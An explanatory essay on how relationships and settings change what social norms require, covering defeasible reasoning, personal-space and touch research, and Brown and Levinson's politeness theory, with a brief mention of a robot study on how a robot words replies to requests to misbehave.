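# How relationship and setting change what social norms require

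## What makes a social norm defeasible

A social norm is a group's shared expectation about how people should behave in a certain kind of situation. For example, people are expected to queue at a counter and to keep some distance from strangers. People rarely write these expectations down, and almost all of them have exceptions. Philosophers call such rules *defeasible*, meaning that a rule applies by default but further facts can stop it from applying. Lawyers have long had to reason with defeasible rules, and computer scientists began studying them when they tried to make machines reason about everyday life.

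Suppose a man sits down 40 cm from a woman who is already on a park bench. We can't tell from this alone whether he has done anything wrong. If they are strangers and the rest of the bench is empty, he has sat too close. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, uses nearly the same case to show what a broken norm feels like. If a stranger sits right beside you when there are plenty of other seats, you may well feel annoyed or confused.

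Friends can be 40 cm apart, and it would look odd if one of them kept as far away as possible. A stranger would need an excuse to come that close. The British Psychological Society reports that in an international survey led by Agnieszka Sorokowska, Norwegians were happy to keep about 40 cm from someone close to them, the smallest distance in the study.

A stranger has an excuse to sit beside someone on a bench if no other space is left. *Women With Obesity Are Not as Curvy as They Think*, a study of everyday behaviour in the Paris area, describes the same pattern on public transport. Middle-class adults travelling alone prefer to sit away from other passengers, but they will sit beside someone rather than stand if no other seat is free.

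If the bench is otherwise empty again but the woman is in tears, a stranger who sits down the same 40 cm from her and asks if she is all right has done something kind, or at least forgivable. If the bench is in a hospital corridor, and she is a patient and he is the nurse who has come to change her dressing, 40 cm is too far away to do the job. These last two verdicts rest on ordinary judgment and not on any experiment, though few readers are likely to dispute them.

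### What counts as a social norm

*The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), gives an influential definition of a social norm in terms of what people expect and prefer. A rule for some type of situation is a social norm in a population if enough people know that the rule exists and applies to that type of situation, and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs. One is an *empirical expectation*: enough other people follow the rule. The other is a *normative expectation*: enough other people think that I should follow it. Some people also need to believe that the others might punish or reward them.

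The preference is therefore conditional. The man on the bench leaves a gap because he thinks people generally do and that the woman would hold it against him if he didn't. If he moved to a town where everyone sat close together and nobody minded, he would have no reason to leave a gap. Bicchieri contrasts this with brushing one's teeth, which people do whatever they expect of others, so it is a shared habit rather than a social norm.

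What people usually do can differ from what they approve of. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) observes that many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do demand that others queue for the coffee. The Paris study needs the same distinction. One of its subjects, Deborah, a woman with obesity, stood in the corner of a subway car although there was a free folding seat next to another passenger. The study counts this as not following the norm, but the other passengers probably would not have blamed her for standing. If nobody demands that a passenger take the last seat, taking it is only a common practice.

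Approval involves two kinds of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes what a person thinks people ought to do from what that person believes *others* think they ought to do, and notes that often only the second belief affects behaviour. The two can differ widely. In a study from the early 1970s, every landlord interviewed in Oregon said he would rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Similarly, every regular in a park might be content to have a stranger sit close, but keep leaving a gap because each supposes the others would hate it.

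On Bicchieri's account, this would still be a norm. A rival account by Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, would seem to rule it out, because it requires that a significant proportion of the group actually hold the attitude and that a significant proportion know this. Bicchieri's account seems better for predicting what people on benches do, since their beliefs about others keep them apart.

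Most of the research on seating and distance measures neither kind of expectation. In *Seat Choice in a Crowded Café*, people who imagined visiting a café alone preferred the seat farther from three others at the table, but they could prefer more room even if there were no norm. The case for a norm rests more on the annoyance that The Ethics Centre describes and on how people talk about those who stand too close. Setman and Kelly (2020) list rules about how close to stand in conversation alongside rules against theft and promise-breaking.

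The bench case may not fall under Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. She reserves the term for situations where people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. She classes etiquette with conventions such as traffic rules, which people can mostly follow without giving anything up. Yet the same chapter uses not touching people one isn't intimate with as an example of a proscription that newcomers learn by trial and error. The bench case could involve a social norm or a convention. If the only shade is at the woman's end, for example, the man's interest conflicts with hers. The label matters little here, because on her account conventions also rest on expectations and conditional preferences.

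### Three ways for the verdict to change

A norm is *context-sensitive* when what it requires depends on the people, place, time or purpose. Most norms seem to be. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* briefly mentions preliminary work in which people were asked which prescriptions held in everyday settings such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of their answers were specific to the setting. This figure does not show how the setting made the difference. The bench case involves at least three mechanisms.

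**The norm contains a variable.** The norm for personal space may simply be "keep the distance that fits the relationship". Friends who sit closer than strangers would then be following the norm, not an exception to it. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson and colleagues, 2023) criticises the popular image of personal space as a fixed bubble because people let friends closer than strangers and their own children closer than friends, and they want more room from the same person at work than at a party.

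The relationship may even change how people's reactions vary with distance. Ashton, Shaw and Worsham (1980), in *Affective reactions to interpersonal distances by friends and strangers*, placed male–female pairs at six distances. Friends reacted more warmly as the distance shrank, while strangers' reactions improved at first and then got worse. A norm that set a single distance and listed exemptions would describe this pattern poorly.

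Whether something counts as an exception depends partly on the rule's wording. Standing close to a friend is an exception to "keep a metre away from other people", but it is an ordinary case of "keep the distance that fits". The second norm is context-sensitive, but the friendship doesn't defeat it.

**The norm does not apply.** The rule about strangers does not cover the type of situation the nurse is in, so he is not breaking it, even for a good reason. Bicchieri's definition ties each norm to a class of situations. A norm of revenge usually does not apply when the death was a proven accident, and people may not expect a norm of reciprocity to hold if the gift was a bribe. On her account, people mostly classify situations without deliberating. They notice cues and compare the situation with ones they remember, and the match activates a norm. A uniform and a tray of dressings would let people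 classify the nurse's situation within a second.

**The norm applies, but something outweighs it.** The crying woman is still a stranger with a claim to be left some room, but her distress is a reason to approach her. In 1930, the philosopher W. D. Ross wrote of *prima facie* obligations, which give good but defeasible grounds for thinking that one ought to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* cites a person's need as a standard example of a fact that gives others a reason to act.

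The more strongly people hold a norm, the more it takes to outweigh it. The norm-competence paper notes that English has a scale of terms for prohibition, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and that people largely agree on their order. Sitting too close to someone is near the mild end, so a small need is enough to justify it.

A *defeater* is a fact that cancels or outweighs a default verdict. The nurse's job cancels the verdict, and the woman's tears outweigh it. Friendship is not a defeater if the norm already takes it into account. We can often tell cancelling from outweighing by whether the person still has some reason to follow the norm. The man who sits down by a crying stranger will probably ask first, and leave if she shakes her head, because he still has some reason to keep his distance. The nurse may be gentle for other reasons, but he doesn't owe anyone an apology for being close.

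The full bench is harder to classify. The norm may be "take the farthest free seat", which again has a blank for the situation to fill. It may instead lapse in a crowd, or the wish to sit down may outweigh it. All three readings permit him to take the last gap, but they differ if the gap is wide enough for him to leave 60 cm between himself and his neighbour instead of 40. If the norm has lapsed, it gives him no reason to leave the extra space. On the other two readings he should leave it, and most people probably would, which counts against the idea that the norm lapses in a crowd.

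These cases differ from a norm disappearing. In the town where everyone crowds together, the rule no longer applies because people no longer hold the expectations that supported it, not because a special fact about the man or the woman defeats it.

### How a true premise can remove a conclusion

In deductive logic, adding premises can yield new conclusions but never invalidates one already proved. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else we learn about him. Logicians call this property monotony.

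In everyday reasoning, a new fact can undo a conclusion even when the premises behind it are still true. Such an inference is called *non-monotonic*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the stock example of a bird named Tweety. Birds usually fly, so we presume that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we drop that conclusion, although Tweety is still a bird and birds still usually fly.

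The bench case works the same way, and its conclusion can change more than once. A man has sat down 40 cm from a stranger on an otherwise empty bench, so we conclude that he should have left more room. When we learn that she is in tears, we withdraw that conclusion. When we learn that she has just told another passer-by she wants to be left alone, we restore it. When we learn that she has also cut her hand badly, we withdraw it again. Every premise is true, none contradicts an earlier one, and each conclusion was reasonable given the facts known at that point.

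Writing a social norm's exceptions into the rule probably cannot restore ordinary deduction, as in "keep your distance from strangers unless the bench is full, or they are in tears, or you are their nurse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why this fails for scientific laws that hold only "other things being equal". The full statement would be hopelessly long, and we know there are exceptions that nobody has met yet or may be able to imagine. Both reasons seem to apply at least as well to manners. The exceptions also have exceptions, as the woman who wants to be left alone shows. Logicians have devised formal default rules to handle this, and moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy go further and deny that general principles guide practical reasoning at all.

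Defeasible rules have a drawback when they guide actions, because a person may learn of an exception only after acting. This is easy to miss in the penguin example, which involves only a belief. Someone who assumed that Tweety could fly can drop that belief on learning that Tweety is a penguin, but the man on the bench can't undo having sat down.

### Context, setting and scene

In this report, the *context* is all the facts that determine the correct verdict, whether or not anyone can see them. The *setting* is the type of place or occasion, such as a park or a hospital. The *scene* is the part of the context that an observer can perceive or that a camera or written description records.

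A photograph of the bench is a scene that shows two people, the gap between them, the free space on either side, and perhaps a uniform or a wet face. It does not show that they have been friends for twenty years, or that she texted him to come. The norm-competence paper's list of what makes up a context includes the room, the time of day, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and the role of the person who has to act. Roles are harder to capture in a photograph than the room is, and the verdict on the bench depended largely on roles.

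People have this problem too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noted that a judge has to decide on an incomplete set of facts, the ones the two parties chose to present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the reason the law needs defeasible reasoning. But the man sitting on the bench knows whether he has met the woman before. A machine that has only the image, or a paragraph describing it, lacks such information unless someone supplies it. According to the same paper, machines in 2019 could not yet recognise who is doing what, in which role and in which place. Better recognition helps, but it cannot recover facts that the image gives no evidence of.

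A photograph can leave out relevant facts, so an observer shouldn't assume that whatever it doesn't show is absent. That assumption is right for puzzles. The computer scientist John McCarthy observed that when a puzzle is about crossing a river by canoe, we assume there is no bridge, since the puzzle would have included one. An observer who sees no sign of friendship in a photograph and concludes that two people are strangers will judge that the man has sat too close, and will have to retract that judgment on learning that they are friends. The observer retracts it because they didn't know about the friendship, not because the norm had an exception.

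But the distance between two people is also evidence of their relationship. Strangers mostly keep away from each other when they can, so two people sitting 40 cm apart on an otherwise empty bench probably know each other. An observer who applied the rule for strangers without considering this would report a violation when the two are more likely friends. The norm-competence paper proposes that machines make this kind of inference, using the norms people seem to be following to narrow down the context.

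## Personal space and touch: how close is right for whom

The American anthropologist Edward T. Hall made an early and influential attempt to quantify how close people stand to friends and to strangers. He coined *proxemics* in 1963 for the study of how people use space, and in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) he divided the distance between two people into four zones. In the table, the distances come from *A Large-Scale Study of Proxemics and Gaze in Groups*, by Miller, DeVeaux and colleagues (2023), the typical uses from McCall's *Proxemics* (2024), and the sensory details from *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, by Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017).

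| Zone | Distance | Typical use | What the senses pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | under 45 cm | touching | heat and smell; vision is blurred |
| Personal | 45–120 cm | family and friends | vision is clear |
| Social | 120–360 cm | acquaintances and strangers | sight and sound only |
| Public | over 360 cm | speeches to groups | louder voices, little eye contact |

Hall linked the zones to what people can sense at each distance. At 30 cm, one person can smell another and feel their warmth, but is too close to see their face clearly. At two metres, they can only see and hear each other. He thought that people control how intimate an encounter is by adjusting how much they sense of the other person.

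The evidence for the exact boundaries is thin. Miller and colleagues note that Hall studied middle-class American adults, and Sorokowska and colleagues add that his theory was often supported only by anecdotes. Hall did not mean the figures as strict rules, and he expected them to vary between cultures. The published figures also differ. Sorokowska and colleagues end the social zone at 210 cm, probably because Hall split each zone into a near and a far phase, and the near phase of the social zone ends at about that distance.

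Hall also sorted cultures into "contact" cultures, which he placed in southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab world, and "noncontact" cultures, which he placed in North America, northern Europe and Asia. People in contact cultures supposedly stand closer and touch more. Many of the early studies that supported this compared foreign and native students in the United States, and other findings have been mixed.

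### Distances in 42 countries

Sorokowska and colleagues tried to gather more solid evidence. In 2013 they surveyed 8,943 people in 42 countries, recruiting them through advertisements, personal contacts and shopping malls to avoid a student sample. Each participant saw a drawing of two figures, A and B, on a scale from 0 to 220 cm, and imagined being A. They then marked how close B could come before a conversation became uncomfortable if B was a stranger, an acquaintance or a close person.

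The paper gives average distances of 135.1 cm for strangers, 91.7 cm for acquaintances and 31.9 cm for people close to the respondent, each within one of Hall's zones. These figures are probably not averages, because they match the intercepts of the paper's statistical model to the decimal place. An intercept is what the model predicts for someone whose age, local temperature and other variables are all zero, unless the analysts first shift those variables so that zero means average. The intercepts' standard errors, 21 to 27 cm, are also far too large for averages of almost 9,000 answers.

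Norwegians kept the smallest average distance from a close person, 40 cm, so the overall average can't be lower than that. For strangers, the country averages ranged from under 90 cm in Argentina, Peru, Ukraine and Bulgaria to over 120 cm in Romania, Hungary and Saudi Arabia, so an overall average of 135 cm looks too high. The order of the three distances agrees with earlier research and is much more reliable than the numbers.

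Age and sex made little difference. Women wanted 3.7 cm more room than men from strangers and 2.7 cm more from acquaintances, but no more from people they were close to. Most earlier studies had found that women stand closer than men. The drawing did not specify B's sex, so some of the women may have been imagining a man. A 70-year-old wanted about 4 cm more room than a 20-year-old from both acquaintances and people they were close to.

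Climate had a larger effect, and its direction depended on the relationship. For every ten-degree increase in average temperature, people wanted strangers about 8 cm nearer and people close to them about 13 cm farther away. The researchers speculate that people in cold places may huddle with those they love. They found no effect of wealth, population growth or the local burden of parasites.

A country's custom for strangers is a poor guide to its custom for friends. MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) reports that Romanians wanted the most space from strangers but some of the least from people they knew well. The Romanian sample had only 56 people, 48 of them women, so I would not rely on it alone.

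The wider data are consistent with it, though. Distance from strangers correlated at 0.69 with distance from acquaintances, but at only 0.38 with distance from close people. Saudi Arabia was also among the countries where people keep strangers farthest away, which fits badly with Hall's idea of contact cultures.

### Where other people may touch

Where people may touch each other also depends on their relationship. For *Topography of social touching depends on emotional bonds between humans*, Suvilehto, Glerean and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,368 people in Finland, France, Italy, Russia and the United Kingdom. Each participant saw front and back outlines of a body with a word for someone they knew, such as a sister or a male friend, and coloured in the areas where that person could touch them. They also rated their emotional bond with the person from 1 to 10.

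Partners could touch almost anywhere, close relatives and friends could touch the head and upper body, and strangers could touch only the hands. Touching the genitals or buttocks was taboo for all but the emotionally closest people.

The share of the body that participants coloured in rose linearly with the strength of the emotional bond. On average, the bond accounted for 54% of the variation, ranging from 45% in Russia to 73% in Finland. The share was barely correlated with how recently they had seen the person (−0.08). A close friend who lives abroad may therefore be allowed to touch more of someone's body than a colleague at the next desk.

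The strength of the bond does not fully explain how much touch people allow. Participants let women touch more of their bodies than they let men in the same relationship, such as a sister compared with a brother, although they also reported stronger bonds with women. Countries differed mainly in how strong the bond had to be before people allowed any touch. The British line reached zero touch at a bond of about 2, and the other countries' lines at 0.5 or below. The increase in touch with each added point of bond did not differ reliably between countries. Finns allowed more touch than Italians, which surprised the Finnish and Italian researchers.

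How much of the body someone may touch seems to depend on how close the relationship is, with local custom raising or lowering the amount. The researchers caution that all five countries are broadly Western and that most of the samples were young and well educated.

The purpose of a touch can matter more than the relationship. For example, people can shake hands with almost anyone. In a separate experiment, 91 Finns reported why they would touch each person they knew. They gave more reasons for touching people they were closer to, but touching to greet or say goodbye did not vary reliably with the relationship.

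### When the setting overrides the relationship

The touch study covered relationships from partners to strangers but left out doctors, nurses and hairdressers. A doctor may press on the abdomen of a patient they have never met, even though the map for strangers marks the abdomen as off limits. The doctor has permission only for the touch that the examination requires. If the patient has come about a sore ankle, the doctor needs to explain why they are touching the abdomen.

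In lifts and crowded trains, strangers have to stand within Hall's intimate zone. The crowding excuses a shoulder pressed against a stranger's, but not groping. The excuse lasts only as long as the crowding, much as on the full bench. Passengers spread out again when the carriage empties, and someone who stayed pressed against a neighbour would soon seem threatening.

In a queue, someone who stands too close to the person in front is a nuisance, and someone who stands three metres back may not seem to be queuing. People may tolerate small gaps in a queue partly because they face each other's backs. In a virtual-reality experiment, Bailenson, Blascovich and colleagues (2003) found that participants kept farther from a virtual person when approaching from the front than from behind.

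The amount of open space matters as well. Miller and colleagues recorded 232 university students who met in small groups in virtual reality, usually for eight weekly sessions of about half an hour. In one of their two studies, the typical pair came within 1.24 m in cramped virtual spaces and 1.53 m in open ones. Across both studies, the typical pair's distance grew from 1.44 m to 2.31 m over the eight weeks, though the students presumably knew each other better by the end. The researchers' explanation is that voices did not usually fade with distance in the software, so nobody had to come close to hear, and that some of the tasks needed space. They had not specified their analysis in advance, so these results are exploratory.

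### Looking away: equilibrium theory

Strangers in a lift tend to avoid facing each other or making eye contact. *Eye-Contact, Distance and Affiliation* (Argyle and Dean, 1965) provides the standard explanation, known as *equilibrium theory*. In this theory, closeness, eye contact and other signals together make up the intimacy of an encounter, and people try to keep the total at the level they want. When a lift forces strangers close together, they compensate by reducing other signals, such as eye contact.

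If this is right, the norm of keeping one's distance still has some force in a lift, and people who can't step back follow it by looking away. A doctor who looks at a patient's knee rather than their face during an examination may be doing something similar, though the doctor also needs to see the knee.

McCall calls the support for the theory mixed. Early experiments found that eye contact increased with distance, as predicted, but critics attributed this to how eye contact was measured. Patterson (1975) describes the objection in *Eye Contact and Distance*. When the two people were farther apart, the observer was usually farther away too, which made it harder to tell a look into the eyes from a look just past them. The observer may therefore have overcounted eye contact at long range.

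Virtual reality avoids that problem because the headset records where the head points. Miller and colleagues found that pairs facing the same way were about 20 cm closer together than pairs facing each other, at typical distances of around 2.7 m. That supports the theory, but the effect is small, and head direction only approximates gaze direction. Bailenson and colleagues found that participants gave more room to computer-controlled characters that held their gaze.

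Other experiments went against the theory. In *Eye contact, physical proximity and laughter* (1975), seven-year-olds sat beside another child while both listened to something funny through headphones. Those who sat closer made *more* eye contact and laughed and smiled more. Schneider and Hansvick (1977), in *Gaze and distance as a function of changes in interpersonal gaze*, had an assistant look at participants and then away, or the reverse. The participants copied the assistant's gaze and did not change their distance.

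Aiello (1977), in *A further look at equilibrium theory*, found that men looked at the other person more as the distance grew, while women looked less once it passed 6.5 feet (about 2 m). He proposed that comfortable distances encourage eye contact, while being too close or too far apart reduces it.

Comfort explains more of these results than a fixed total of intimacy does. The children sharing a joke were presumably happy to be close, so they had nothing to offset, whereas strangers in a lift did not choose to be close. Equilibrium theory can explain the children's behaviour by saying that they wanted more intimacy, but it predicts nothing if its defenders adjust the desired level after each result. They need to know beforehand how much closeness two people want, and the obvious way to estimate this is from the relationship between them.

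### Three explanations, and a friend who stands too far away

One explanation of personal space is that distance gives people time to react if someone turns out to be dangerous. A woman known as S.M., who has complete damage to both amygdalae (brain structures involved in fear), seems to have no personal space boundary. Monkeys with similar damage also stay closer to others. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave angry virtual characters more room than happy ones. The 42-country survey also fits this explanation, since women wanted extra room from strangers and acquaintances but not from people close to them.

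The need for protection explains limits on touch less well than it explains personal distance. Suvilehto and colleagues asked 76 Finns to mark where their bodies were sensitive to pain, to touch and to pleasure. The areas where permission to touch depended most on the relationship matched the pleasure map best (a correlation of 0.45) and the pain map worst (0.21). If people restricted touch mainly to avoid injury, the pain map should have matched more closely.

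Another explanation is that people are controlling their arousal, meaning how stimulated and alert they feel. Someone standing very close is a lot to see, hear and smell. Miller and colleagues mention a study in which participants walked wider around a virtual character that spoke more loudly. In Patterson's version, closeness first raises arousal, which the person then interprets as pleasant or unpleasant. That would explain why friends and strangers react so differently to the same 40 cm. In Joseph Cappella and John Greene's version, arousal depends on how much the other person's behavior differs from what one expected.

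Distance may also signal how intimate people are. People keep farther from those they dislike, and McCall cites studies in which this avoidance revealed prejudice about disability, obesity or ethnicity, sometimes in people who did not acknowledge it. Others therefore have some reason to read a large gap as coldness.

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when a friend stops two metres away to talk. The protection account predicts no discomfort, because a friend is even less dangerous at a distance. Simple arousal control predicts mild understimulation, which a step forward or a louder voice would fix. The version based on surprise predicts discomfort, because friends usually come closer. Only the signal account explains why the friend seems cold or annoyed, and why one may wonder what one has done.

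The signal account also explains why an excuse works. If the friend says "I've got a cold", standing two metres away no longer offends, because the gap no longer means dislike. Protection explains why the friend stayed back. These are predictions from the theories rather than experimental results, but they suggest that fear and arousal probably explain much of why strangers keep apart, while the meaning of the gap explains why a friend can be too far away.

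### Norms, preferences and real distances

The 42-country survey measured preferences, because participants reported when they would feel comfortable, not what they thought others expected or would disapprove of. The touch study came closer to measuring a norm because participants reported what they would allow, but each person was still setting rules for their own body. A person may refuse hugs from cousins while knowing that the family expects them to accept.

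The strong agreement between participants suggests that shared expectations shaped many of their answers, but they could also agree because people have similar bodies and fears. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask each person what they prefer and what they think others expect, then test which answer predicts how close they stand to others. Some preferences also adapt less than norms do. McCall reports findings that autistic people's preferences may be unusually rigid across situations, though their behaviour varies widely and social anxiety may explain it better.

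It is also unclear whether the distances people mark on a drawing match the distances they keep in real life. Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that preferences and real choices can differ, though they say some of their findings agree with experiments on real pairs. They add that the phrase "close relationship" could have prompted people to choose a close distance, and that answering all three questions together may have made each answer depend slightly on the others. A sex difference of under 4 cm on such a scale is not enough to show that women really stand farther away. These problems are less likely to explain the much larger difference between the distances chosen for strangers and for close people.

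Suvilehto and colleagues also relied on self-reports, but noted that their results generally agreed with studies that observed people touching. Self-reports can still be wrong in particular cases. For example, someone marking on a screen where acquaintances may touch them might leave the shoulders blank, yet not mind a pat on the shoulder at work.

Stated preferences changed quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers compared nearly 14,000 answers from two international surveys, one from two years before the pandemic and one from May and June 2021, during a lull in infections. Preferred distances had grown by 54%. Fear of infection could have caused this, and so could the official advice to keep apart, which gave people a new expectation to follow. Because the second survey took place during the pandemic, it can't show whether preferred distances have since shrunk. But the 2013 distances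 are a poor guide to what people wanted in 2021, and they may be out of date now.

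## Politeness: how the relationship changes the right words

People choose their words to suit the relationship. Someone who needs £2 for the bus can say "lend me two quid" to a friend, but would probably apologise before asking a stranger. The best-known explanation comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published it in 1978 and reissued it as a book, *Politeness*, in 1987. They argue that the same few concerns lie behind polite speech in many languages, and give a formula for how much politeness a request needs.

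### Face and threats to it

Brown and Levinson's theory starts from *face*, a person's public self-image. They took the term from the sociologist Erving Goffman, and it means roughly what it does in "losing face". They divide it into *negative face*, the desire to act freely, without others imposing, and *positive face*, the desire for approval and appreciation.

A *face-threatening act* is anything a person says or does that goes against one of these wants. Asking for a loan threatens the hearer's negative face because it presses them to part with money, while criticism threatens positive face. The category is very wide. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, lists offering, thanking and even addressing someone among the acts that impinge on face in this theory.

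A speaker has five options, which the table lists from the least careful to the most. The wordings are invented.

| Strategy | What the speaker does | Asking for £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | asks outright | "Lend me £2." |
| Positive politeness | asks, and stresses closeness or approval | "Mate, you're a lifesaver, lend us £2?" |
| Negative politeness | asks, and acknowledges the intrusion | "I'm so sorry to ask, but could you possibly lend me £2?" |
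| Off record | hints | "Oh no, I've left my wallet at home." |
| Silence | does not ask | (walks home) |

Positive and negative politeness both soften the request, but speakers use "mate" to claim closeness and "I'm so sorry to ask" to acknowledge that there isn't much. Teaching material from Hong Kong Polytechnic University suggests protecting negative face by making it easier for the hearer to say no, or by making the favour sound very small. A hint makes it easier still, because the hearer can either offer the money or just sympathise, without having to refuse.

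### Adding up the weight of a request

Brown and Levinson propose that speakers choose between these options by estimating how serious the threat is:

W = D + P + R

*W* is the weight of the face-threatening act. *D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, roughly how unfamiliar they are to each other, though Brown and Levinson also count how socially different they are. *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, meaning how far the hearer can impose their own plans over the speaker's. *R* is the size of the imposition, as the speaker's culture ranks it.

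Social distance is the same for both people in a relationship, but one can have more power than the other. A request from an employee to a manager therefore calls for more politeness than the same request from the manager to the employee.

The scores below are invented to show how the formula works. Nobody measured them.

| Request | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 from a friend | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
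| £2 from a stranger | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| £2,000 from a friend | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The theory predicts that a higher total moves the speaker further down the list of strategies, but it gives no thresholds for these moves. Suppose the speaker uses positive politeness at a total of 4 and negative politeness at 8. The speaker then asks the friend, "Mate, lend us £2 for the bus?" and the stranger, "Excuse me, I'm really sorry to bother you, but I've lost my wallet. Could you possibly lend me £2 for the bus?" The loan is the same size and neither hearer has power over the speaker, so the whole difference comes from social distance.

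The third row shows that two requests can have the same total weight and still need different words. Asking a friend for £2,000 weighs as much as asking a stranger for £2, so the formula predicts equal care. Most people would be careful in both cases, but about different things. They would apologise to the stranger for the interruption, and they would explain to the friend why they need so much and when they can repay it.

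### What the experiments found

The evidence supports the basic prediction fairly well. In *Reconsidering power and distance*, Spencer-Oatey (1996) reports that linguists had tested it on requests, apologies, orders and disagreements, and that very many of the studies found power and social distance significant.

Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-nam Yang ran some of the most direct tests, with participants in the United States and South Korea. Their 1990 study, as Spencer-Oatey describes it, compared very good, long-standing friends with people who hardly knew each other, and varied whether the hearer's position was higher than, equal to or lower than the speaker's. In experiments published in 1992, participants worded requests for different situations. Their requests were more polite when the hearer had more power, when the two people were less close and when the favour was larger, as the theory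 predicts.

When one of the three factors was already high, however, the others tended to make less difference, so their effects did not simply add up. The formula adds 4 points when a stranger replaces a friend, whether the loan is £2 or £2,000. In practice, someone asking for £2,000 is careful with anybody, so the switch to a stranger changes the wording less.

This result is evidence against simple addition, but weaker evidence than it may seem. Speakers could be adding up the three variables and still run out of ways to be more polite as the total rises. If a request for £2,000 already contains an apology, an explanation and a promise to repay, the speaker may have little to add when the weight increases further.

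Social distance has been the least reliable of the three factors. Leslie Baxter's 1984 study, *An investigation of compliance-gaining as politeness*, gave each of 155 people one of eight imaginary situations and asked how likely they were to use each of 32 tactics. People who imagined a close relationship chose more polite tactics, the opposite of the prediction.

Baxter's descriptions of the two relationships may explain this. The close person was "someone you regard as a good friend". The distant one was a member of a project group whom the participant did not feel close to and had little desire to befriend. The participant therefore liked the friend more as well as knowing them better, and people may be nicer to those they like. In 1988, Ben Slugoski and William Turnbull separated liking from familiarity by describing two teachers who either had run a course together for ten years or had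 almost no contact, and who either liked or disliked each other.

Spencer-Oatey found that researchers had used "distance" for at least six things, including how often two people meet, how long they have known each other, how alike they are socially and whether they like each other. Some studies classed friends as close, others as intermediate, and a few even used "high" social distance to mean a close relationship. Two studies may therefore seem to disagree only because they define distance differently.

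A similar difficulty affects a Dutch study by Koppen, Ernestus and Van Mulken (2019), *The influence of social distance on speech behavior*. Twenty-five people retold short films to the researchers' assistants, and they told the stories differently to strangers than to partners they had got to know. But the strangers always acted formally and the familiar partners always informally, so the speakers may have been copying the listener's manner.

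People from different cultures also seem to weigh the variables differently. *Politeness in power-asymmetrical e-mail requests of Korean and American corporate employees* reports that power mattered more than familiarity to Korean employees, and that this was less true of American employees. The Korean employees also differed from one another depending on how much experience they had of other cultures. The formula could account for these differences by multiplying each variable by a weight for the culture or the person. It would then fit more of the data, but it would predict little until somebody measured the weights.

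### Wolfson's bulge

In *The Bulge*, Wolfson (1986) studied everyday speech among middle-class Americans, such as compliments and invitations, and concluded that people talk to intimates and strangers in surprisingly similar ways. They use their most elaborate speech with people in between, such as acquaintances, co-workers and casual friends. A graph of elaborateness against social distance would therefore bulge in the middle, a pattern that the formula cannot produce by itself.

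How people make an invitation depends on their relationship. A husband tells his wife that dinner is at seven. Two acquaintances are more likely to agree that they should have lunch sometime, then ask about each other's week, and settle on a day only after several exchanges, if at all. Wolfson argues that intimates and strangers both know what their relationship is, while acquaintances could still become friends or drift apart, so they use the conversation to find out which is happening.

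The problem for Brown and Levinson's theory appears if we give an acquaintance an invented social distance of 3. Asking for a £2 loan then weighs 4 with a friend, 6 with the acquaintance and 8 with a stranger. Other scores would also put the acquaintance in the middle, as long as greater social distance adds weight, so the theory predicts that the stranger hears at least as much politeness as the acquaintance. The 42-country survey by Sorokowska and colleagues found that preferred physical distance does follow that order.

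Defenders of the formula can reply that people ask strangers for smaller things, such as the time or directions, and acquaintances for larger ones, such as a lift to the airport. With invented scores again, the stranger's total might be 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 and the acquaintance's 3 + 1 + 4 = 8. Observers who recorded everyday speech would then hear more elaborate requests between acquaintances, even though social distance still added weight. The theory also predicts that people will keep quiet when a request is too heavy, so observers would miss the large requests that people decided not to make to strangers. A fair test would hold the favour constant, as Holtgraves and Yang did.

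That reply works for requests but is weaker for compliments and invitations, which people often use to build a relationship rather than to soften an imposition. A formula for threats explains little about why acquaintances compliment each other so often.

The bulge also has critics. Boxer (1993), in *Social distance and speech behaviour*, studied indirect complaints, such as grumbling about a late bus to someone who is not to blame for it. She found them almost as often among strangers as among friends. Complaining together builds rapport, so this suggests that people do make some effort with strangers. Wolfson's pattern probably holds for only some kinds of speech.

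### Why formality can sound cold

If speakers choose words to fit a relationship, hearers can infer the relationship from the words. Suppose the friend in the loan example hears the wording meant for a stranger, which suits a weight of 8. The friend knows that they have no power over the speaker (P = 1) and that £2 is a small favour (R = 2), so they can infer a social distance of 8 − 1 − 2 = 5. The speaker seems to be treating them as a stranger, and they will probably wonder what they did to cause it. Stopping two metres away to talk to a friend has much the same effect.

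A friend who hears an overly polite request might infer social distance, but they might instead conclude that the favour is bigger than it sounds and ask whether everything is all right. They might also decide that the speaker is joking. "Might I trouble you for two pounds, kind sir?" is funny between friends because neither of them believes the relationship it implies. Just after a quarrel, the same sentence could hurt. Heavy apology can also suggest that the speaker expected the friend to mind, when friends generally expect to do each other small favours.

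Too much friendliness can also go wrong, since calling someone "mate" claims a closeness they may not accept. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, tested something similar with a robot. Thirty-one people asked it to misbehave, for example by handing over a teammate's pay code or joining in a harmless prank. The robot replied to each request in four ways, matching the four spoken strategies. People judged the direct, formal replies more effective and more appropriate than the indirect, informal ones, one of which began "Hey friend".

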